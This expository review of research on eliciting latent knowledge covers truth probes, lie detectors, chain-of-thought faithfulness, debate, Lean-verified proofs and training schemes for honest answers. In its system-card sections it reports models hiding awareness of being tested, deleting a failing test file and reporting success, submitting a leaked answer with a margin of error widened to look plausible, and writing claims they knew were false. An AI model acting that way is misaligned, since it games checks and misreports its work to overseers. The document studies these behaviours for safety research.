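The definitions may account for part of this gap. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but knows it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task and each question. It would then encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, even though no question was harder than any other. Real failures are less random and are concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions. Models can also pick the answer from a list as well for reversed questions as for direct ones, so there does seem to be a real problem with recall.

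Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that many of language models' errors come from trouble starting the answer. They gave 16 open models the first token (a short chunk of text) of the correct answer. That alone corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token made the models less accurate.

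A hint like this also gives away information, since an answer that starts with "Vol" can't be BMW. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognized them. But searching through possible first characters without using the correct answer helped little, because the models favored their own wrong beginnings. An engineer asking about a crack that no inspector can find would face the same obstacle, because she wouldn't know how the correct answer begins.

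Other gaps look less like forgetting. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares models' choices with those of probes. The gap was fairly small on tests of knowledge and much larger on tests of reasoning and social bias. In one bias test, about half the questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "undetermined". A small Llama model chose it in 13–27% of cases, while probes on the same model chose it in 38–51%. The paper's hypothesis is that models override what they encode because they favor definite answers. Evaluators who reward confident replies could cause this tendency, but the comparison doesn't show where it came from.

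### Looking for truth without an answer key

All of these probes learned from questions with known answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without the known answers. Their reason was close to Christiano's, that human answers and ratings contain errors a model can learn.

Their method was contrast-consistent search, the consistency test that Mallen and colleagues later tried on their "Alice" and "Bob" models. Take the question "Is this bearing damaged?" and record the model's internal activity once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe turns each record into a probability of being true, $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$. The researchers then train the probe, over many questions, to make this quantity small:

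$$\big(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1\big)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything. Neither part uses the correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

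*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that consistency is too weak a test, because many properties other than truth satisfy it, such as "most Westerners believe this". In the factory example, an inspector who would call a bearing damaged wouldn't also call it sound, so a probe that tracks the inspector's verdict is perfectly consistent. Consistency therefore can't separate the intended policy from the instrumental one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument.

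Training a probe on statements with known answers doesn't remove the difficulty. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained this way. On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not", even after the probe had trained on other negated sentences. Training on more negated sentences might fix that fault. Separating "true" from "true and easy to verify" is harder, because people can only label statements that somebody has verified.

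### When to say that a model believes something

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief:

- Accuracy: it mostly matches the truth on questions where the model should have the right answer.
- Coherence: it gives compatible verdicts on a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on numbers.
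- Use: the model relies on it when it works out what to write.

A representation can meet each of the four standards to varying degrees, and no single standard is enough. Uniformity matters most for moving from questions people can check to questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. Earlier researchers had found that the pattern marking truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

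The standard of use resembles a condition that Christiano and colleagues set for knowledge. Researchers can test it by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers change as expected. But this test is difficult to apply to beliefs in general, because true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform or to deceive, and what it writes with them depends on that goal.

### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

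Later work found other ways a probe can succeed without detecting truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it learned. When a strong association in the training data leads a model to give a false answer, its activity looks much like it does for a true answer, and standard detectors fail.

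A probe may also just detect which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activity or the activity of a different model reading the same question. The other model's activity usually worked about as well, partly because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one of the models got right, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on mathematics. So models seem to have some private information about their own answers, but much less than a probe's overall accuracy suggests.

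In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models role-play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tried were unreliable in this setting, particularly at telling true from false answers given by the same character.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning remained fairly accurate (82%, where guessing would score 50%), partly because Cooney had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading that same reasoning. Cooney concludes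 that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Reasons that models leave out

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives researchers another place to look for unreported information. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic popularized the standard experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Averaged across six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

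Newer studies examine a model's reasoning separately from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss about two-thirds of the cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the reasoning.

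These rates depend heavily on how researchers count a disclosure. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models disclosed 69.7% of hints according to one automated method and 82.6% according to another. The choice of method mattered most for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. In a rough keyword count from the same study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Because rates vary so much between models, hints and scoring methods, the rise from Chen and colleagues' figures to the newer ones doesn't show that models have become more open.

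An omission is also hard to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its version of the experiment, the prompt says that a Stanford professor favors a certain option. The remark might lead a model to look at that option more closely, find an argument for it, and report the argument accurately. The model's switch to the hinted option shows that the hint had an effect, but not that the model represented the effect and left it out. People are often unaware of what swayed them, and a model may lack the information too.

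One way to look for unreported knowledge is to ask a model about its reasoning in a separate conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines reasoning that reached an answer through a plainly illogical step without admitting it. People confirmed such a step in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses, and in a fresh conversation the model found a clearly illogical step in all 13. This suggests it could recognize the mistakes, but the evidence is much weaker because it also raised false alarms on 40 of the 69 questions in the test.

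### Internal signs in Anthropic's system cards

Developers can examine their newest models in ways that outsiders can't, and they publish some of the results in *system cards*, the safety reports released alongside a model. For the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a plain-language description, much as an activation oracle does.

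The tool showed that models sometimes seemed to suspect they were being tested without saying so. Anthropic's summary of the technique, *Natural language autoencoders*, gives an example from a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail. Claude didn't mention any suspicion, but the tool's description of its activity included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In the audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and in most of those the model didn't express it. The figure was roughly 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work inside the company, so the tool wasn't finding suspicion everywhere.

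Anthropic also tested whether an earlier version of the model used this information. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, the model behaved somewhat worse, mainly by cooperating more with misuse. The effect on deception was small. This is the kind of evidence the standard of use calls for, and it suggests that this information modestly affected the model's behavior.

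Another case is closer to the instrumental policy. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote anything about grading, but the tool produced descriptions such as "grading will check this" around the deletion. The prompt had mentioned a reward, so it isn't surprising that the model represented a grader. Anthropic didn't test whether these unstated representations affected what the model did, and describes the phenomenon as rare.

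Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists several similar patterns. In one, the model's activity indicates that a caveat matters, but its response omits the caveat. In another, the model makes something up while internally representing it as made up. These are the most direct reports so far of a widely used model holding back something relevant. But the investigators looked at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the patterns are.

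The investigator that searched the transcripts was itself a Claude model, although people reviewed its findings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same family as the model under test may agree because they share assumptions. The descriptions of internal activity could also be wrong, as those from activation oracles often are.

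Some of the evidence in the two cards doesn't depend on reading internal activity. In one set of coding tasks, Anthropic left the solution somewhere the model could find it, and Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. In a test of honesty under pressure, the same model followed its instructions and wrote that the moon landing was faked. It had already noted in its reasoning that the claim was false and seemed "low-harm", so poor recall can't explain the answer.

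An early version of Mythos Preview was instructed not to read certain database records, but a search that was accidentally too broad showed it the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the stated margin of error so that the result would look, as it wrote in its reasoning, "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic didn't see this behavior in the final version.

In all these cases, the investigators could check the model's report against a record, such as the deleted file or the search that exposed the answer. If a model left out a caveat about a crack that no inspector could find, the investigators would have only a description of the model's internal activity and could not check whether it was true.

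## Proposed ways to obtain the unreported answers

If a model has information about a crack that no inspector can find, its developers can try to change what evaluators can check, how the model's answers are rewarded, or which of several equally high-scoring models training tends to produce. Christiano listed possible responses in 2020. He saw no obvious way forward but thought several were worth pursuing, and researchers have since tested some of them.

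### Helping evaluators check more

*Amplification* helps a person judge a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. To decide whether a bearing is damaged, an engineer might ask AI assistants whether the recording contains a regular knock, whether its rhythm matches the speed of the balls, and whether a loose bolt could make the same sound. The assistants can split these questions further, until each piece is small enough for a person to check. Developers then train a new model to give directly the answer that the engineer reached with help, and use it as the assistant in the next round:

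$$M_{t+1} \approx \text{Amplify}(H, M_t)$$

Here $H$ is the engineer, $M_t$ is the current assistant, and "Amplify" is the procedure of splitting the question and combining the answers.

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. If one AI claims that a cracked bearing is sound, its opponent has the same information and gains by exposing the lie. The method relies on a lie being harder to defend than to refute.

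Christiano, who had proposed amplification, doubted that either method would be enough on its own. In amplification, people and their assistants reach conclusions by steps that people can follow, but a network may contain knowledge that no such steps would produce. Models trained on amplification's results would never learn to report that knowledge. Christiano still considered amplification the best concrete strategy to scale up, because it narrows the gap in speed, size and experience between people and the AI they train.

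Christiano and colleagues developed this doubt through a series of proposals and counterexamples. One proposal is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the inspectors. In the factory, a mechanic could damage some bearings in ways that inspectors will miss, then label those bearings. A model that imitates the inspectors would be penalized for getting them wrong. But suppose a mechanic could think of 100 kinds of damage. A model can get a perfect score by answering as an inspector would after checking for all 100, and it will still miss a crack whose cause no human understands.

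Developers could instead use AI assistants to improve human understanding by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. The 2021 report accepts that amplification or debate might make such assistants honest and capable. Its counterexample is that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a network, may learn some facts more efficiently than humans can through science, even with AI help. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could cost much more to train.

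The difference in cost matters because a solution to ELK has to cost about as much as ordinary training. Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory spends $10 million on training and its network learns a subtle sign of metal fatigue. Assisted scientists would need $100 million to discover and explain the same sign. With only $10 million, they can't use it to label any bearings, so a model can match every label by giving the answers that the best-informed humans would give. That model will miss the cracks that only the network can detect. Nobody has measured how often the costs differ this much, and science may be cheaper for many facts.

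A more speculative method, called imitative generalization, uses machine learning to search for the change in people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. People then adopt the changed picture and use it to label the data. With this method, people would not have to discover everything through science, but the most predictive picture might not include the concepts "bearing" or "crack", in which case the problem of ontology mismatch would return.

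### Tests of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about one of ten unfamiliar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, then chose again after an exchange with an AI. About half started with a false general belief about the subject.

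Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be the false one, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups using weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

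Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation from code and logic problems, where debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

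The claim that lies are hard to defend has some support. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when arguing for the side they believed, although the models sometimes produced better arguments for the other side. These debaters weren't trained to win, and such training could weaken the advantage of honesty. The paper cites two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. In one, the models cheated less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In the other, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

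Each experiment needed questions with known answers. If two AIs disagree about a crack that leaves no sign an inspector could use to find it, the judge can only decide which argument sounds better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

One question on Christiano's 2020 list was whether an argument is correct, which people usually can't check. Computers can now check mathematical proofs directly, even when no person has understood them.

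On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking.

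The Lean community certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the case for doing so has four parts:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
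- The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from AI. The 265-page draft of November 22 still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements it leaves unproved. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they could follow it.

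This works because the score depends on the proof itself, not on anyone's opinion of it. Christiano's BAD, which outputs whatever will score best, is harmless here because it needs a valid proof to score well. The kernel can be far less capable than the AI that found the proof, and it doesn't need access to the AI's beliefs.

BAD could still exploit a bug in the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a brief surge of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner has not seen an AI try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false proof. Alpöge's proof passed this checker too.

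A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it is intended to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in the natural numbers for $n \ge 3$. This is false in Lean because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would reject any proof of this false statement, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than the one intended. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

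Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI has therefore made many more arguments accessible in the sense defined in 2020, and people don't have to trust the AI that wrote them.

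Outside mathematics, a proof establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. A model could prove that certain readings, together with certain laws of vibration, imply a crack, but the factory would still have to check that those laws fit its machine and that the sensor was working. In 2020, Christiano was skeptical that deduction could justify most interesting conclusions over the long term. The Riemann proof gives little reason to change that view about facts such as the state of a bearing, which nobody can deduce from axioms.

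### Making honest answers cheaper to learn

Christiano's 2021 post on teaching models to answer honestly proposes three steps to remove the instrumental policy's advantage. It uses the hypothetical figures from the simplicity argument, 10,000 bits for honest translation and 1,000 bits for predicting human answers.

The first step is to train one network with two outputs, or "heads". One head gives the honest answer and the other predicts what a human would say. Training first determines both heads and the half of the world model that leaves out how people answer questions. It then fills in the other half, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions with reliable labels.

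The agreement condition saves bits because very few possible descriptions of people would have them use language correctly on all those questions. Once the honest head has specified correct usage, the description of people doesn't have to specify it again. If this saves the full 10,000 bits, the cost for a world model of $N$ bits is

$$\left(\frac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\frac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000$$

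which is the same as for the instrumental policy alone.

In the second step, developers try to break this tie by adding questions that people ordinarily get wrong. The correct labels come from a more careful process that uses recordings, many witnesses and AI assistance. A first head that predicts ordinary human answers no longer fits the data. It could instead predict the careful process's answers, so Christiano assumes that describing that process takes 2,000 bits.

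| First head, which gives the answers | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Ordinary human answers | 11,000 | 10,000 | **1,000** |
| Honest | Careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Careful process | Careful process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The most dangerous competitor combines a first head that predicts the careful process with a second that predicts ordinary answers. It requires at least 2,000 bits before any reduction, so the plan fails if agreement between the two heads reduces that by more than 1,000 bits. Christiano called the set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

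The third step deals with wrong labels. Developers can train only on clear comparisons between answers, and they can also ask the model to explain how a label might be mistaken. The model may be able to point out the harmful mistakes, because those are the ones it understands.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger worked through the first step and found many ways it could fail, mainly because a network can use a free condition for other purposes. It could check that its world model predicts one part of each training input from another, instead of checking that its heads agree. That could remove much of the complexity of specifying the world model and leave the network with an honest head no advantage.

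Hubinger's fix is to require the heads to agree on all possible inputs, so that the condition reveals nothing about the training data. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the requirement has to apply only to questions they understand. The network can then satisfy it by describing people who understand nothing, whom Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". A less extreme way is to describe people who never get into complicated situations, such as living for a million years, which leaves the heads less to agree about.

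Hubinger had a partial fix for the second trick, but considered the first trick "basically fatal" to the repaired version. One possible solution is to require agreement only on basic facts, if someone can define those facts without referring to human understanding. Neither post reports an experiment. Christiano expected few of the details to survive, but the idea that honest translation could help offset its own complexity may last longer.

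### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Developers could also reward agreement between separate models. In 2020, Christiano suggested that if two models can't communicate but must tell the same story, the truth might be the easiest story for them to coordinate on. He thought this particular scheme was unlikely to work. One reason for doubt is that the models could coordinate just as well on what an inspector would say.

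Economists study a subtler method called *peer prediction*, which rewards an answer for helping somebody predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model called the expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$, then reads another participant's answer $A_s$ and estimates it again. The second participant earns

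$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 10% to 40%, the reward is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to compute this reward, and the expert can be weak because it only predicts answers and doesn't judge them.

Two theorems support the method. The first shows that if all the models start with the same probabilities for how their answers are related, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, meaning that no model can expect to gain by changing only its own policy. No other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. The second theorem shows that approximately the same result holds without the shared starting probabilities if the group of models is large and varied.

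In the main training test, Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful. Training with peer prediction restored most of the lost truthfulness, using an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. In evaluations, AI judges did worse than chance when they directly rated answers from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert.

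The theorem assumes that each model has one private answer, which it either reports or distorts. But a model facing the ELK problem could report either its own belief or its prediction of a human's verdict. Suppose half of all bearings are cracked, and two models each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a bearing is cracked, with independent errors. Their honest answers agree 82% of the time, so each model scores about 0.32 bits per bearing on average. Now suppose inspectors call half the bearings damaged, and both models can predict the verdicts perfectly. If both report the predicted verdict, each scores a full bit per bearing. In this example, peer prediction rewards the models more for imitating the inspectors than for reporting their own beliefs.

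Many entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest suggested a related reward, which is higher when a model's answers help a second AI with some task. These were the largest group of prize-winning proposals. The center's counterexample is a model that gives false answers but can pass useful information to the second AI through its choice of words. Short, fixed answers make this harder, but a model could still encode information in its answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

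### Describing a better evaluator

The instrumental policy depends on the evaluator it expects, so developers might get better answers by describing a better evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator's faults. People who later use the model describe an evaluator with no faults. Each experiment includes a control with the labels shuffled so that they no longer match the feedback.

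In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on political answers written from four partisan perspectives, and labeled each answer with its perspective. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which did not appear in training. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the method undid only part of the damage from the biased data. The AI that scored the answers was related to the one that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the results.

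The other experiment used Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The reward depended on a suggestibility score $s$:

| | The user's sum is right | The user's sum is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model says "correct" | the larger of 1 and $s$ | $s$ |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label showed the model how suggestible the evaluator was. In testing, with the label set to 0%, the model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with about 48% for both kinds of control. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label well, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

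The table of rewards also shows why this test was fairly easy. Whenever $s$ is below 1, rejecting a wrong sum already earns more than accepting it. During training, the model therefore saw evaluators who rewarded honesty, with a label identifying them, and only had to extend the pattern to a stricter evaluator. No such examples exist for a crack that every available inspector misses. The model would have to work out what an inspector with perfect knowledge would reward, and act on that even if it recognized that no such inspector was there. The o3 experiments, in which honesty varied with beliefs about the grader, give this method some promise, but they also suggest it may depend on the model believing the label.

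### Choosing among models with the same score

When honest and instrumental answers score equally well, developers can try to make training favor the honest model for some other reason. One option is to penalize computation, but this fails if a model needs little computation to copy an inspector's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues still found this more promising than penalizing complexity, because they couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give honesty a lasting advantage.

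*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing a model for relying on results that it computes late. In the diamond example, the AI would normally work out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. But a careful robber might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. The AI then knows that people will believe the diamond is safe before it knows whether the robber will take it. A model that reports what people will believe can therefore answer earlier than one that reports where the diamond is, so the penalty would not rule it out.

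Comparing answers across similar situations could expose a model that imitates a human viewer instead of answering honestly. The Alignment Research Center describes a robber who hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up too quickly for the camera to catch. Honest answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, while a model that imitates the viewer switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalize sudden switches, but they would need a way to tell which situations the model represents as similar. The size of an internal change may not show this, because if the model stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

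Christiano's 2020 list includes using earlier versions of a model to check later ones. If weak models answer straightforwardly and stronger ones learn to give answers that score well, at some point the reason for an answer should change, even if the answer doesn't. A version from just before that point might help people notice the change. Christiano worried that such methods would be brittle. In the experiments on o3, even the early version's honesty depended partly on its beliefs about its grader, so an earlier version may already have some of the fault it is supposed to detect. It may also have less knowledge than the later version.

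Another option is feedback from a model's internals. In 2020, Christiano knew of no concrete proposal for this and no clear obstacle to it. Researchers have since used probes and activation oracles to recover some knowledge planted in models. Using such tools to choose or train a model is riskier than using them to examine one, because selection can favor models that the tools misread. For example, the Alignment Research Center argues that penalizing any model whose internals resemble a predictor of human behavior could lead training to produce a scrambled version of that predictor that passes the test.

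Developers might also try to keep a model from learning enough about its training to predict its score. Christiano compared this to "security by obscurity" and expected it to fail as models became more capable. He preferred to rely on random choices the model can't see, or an evaluator too capable for the model to simulate.

### Designing systems instead of searching for them

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint concluded more radically that Christiano had shown a general weakness of searching for programs that score well. To know whether a model is honest, people have to understand the algorithm inside it. Engineers normally get this understanding by designing a system from the start, as they do with airplanes, railroads and microwave ovens. Flint compared the search for programs to making chopsticks by producing sticks of every shape and then scoring them, which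 no manufacturer does.

A commenter added that a design comes with an explanation of why it should work, unlike a search, which shows only that something did. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, combines the two by using a search over possible moves that its designers specified and a network that learned to evaluate positions. Its successor MuZero learned more of the process and did only somewhat better, according to the same commenter. If the advantage of learning is that small, developers might give it up for a system they understand better.

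Another commenter, who was working on a hand-designed architecture, doubted that design would remove the problem. Even if developers understood every part of an AI when they first switched it on, reading a book would give it ideas that nobody put there, and people would again have to find out what it knows. Flint agreed that a designed AI would probably still search for explanations and plans, but thought design should at least play a part in choosing its basic architecture.

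Christiano welcomed the success of design in other fields but replied that search was currently performing far better in AI. He also questioned the contrast between design and search, because "design" mostly means finding some way to do the job, and AI had no history of competitive designs to build on. His main hope for design was that AI systems might become the designers, which would let design benefit from large amounts of computing power, as search already does. Until then, he preferred to work on making search safe, and would turn to design if making search safe looked hopeless.
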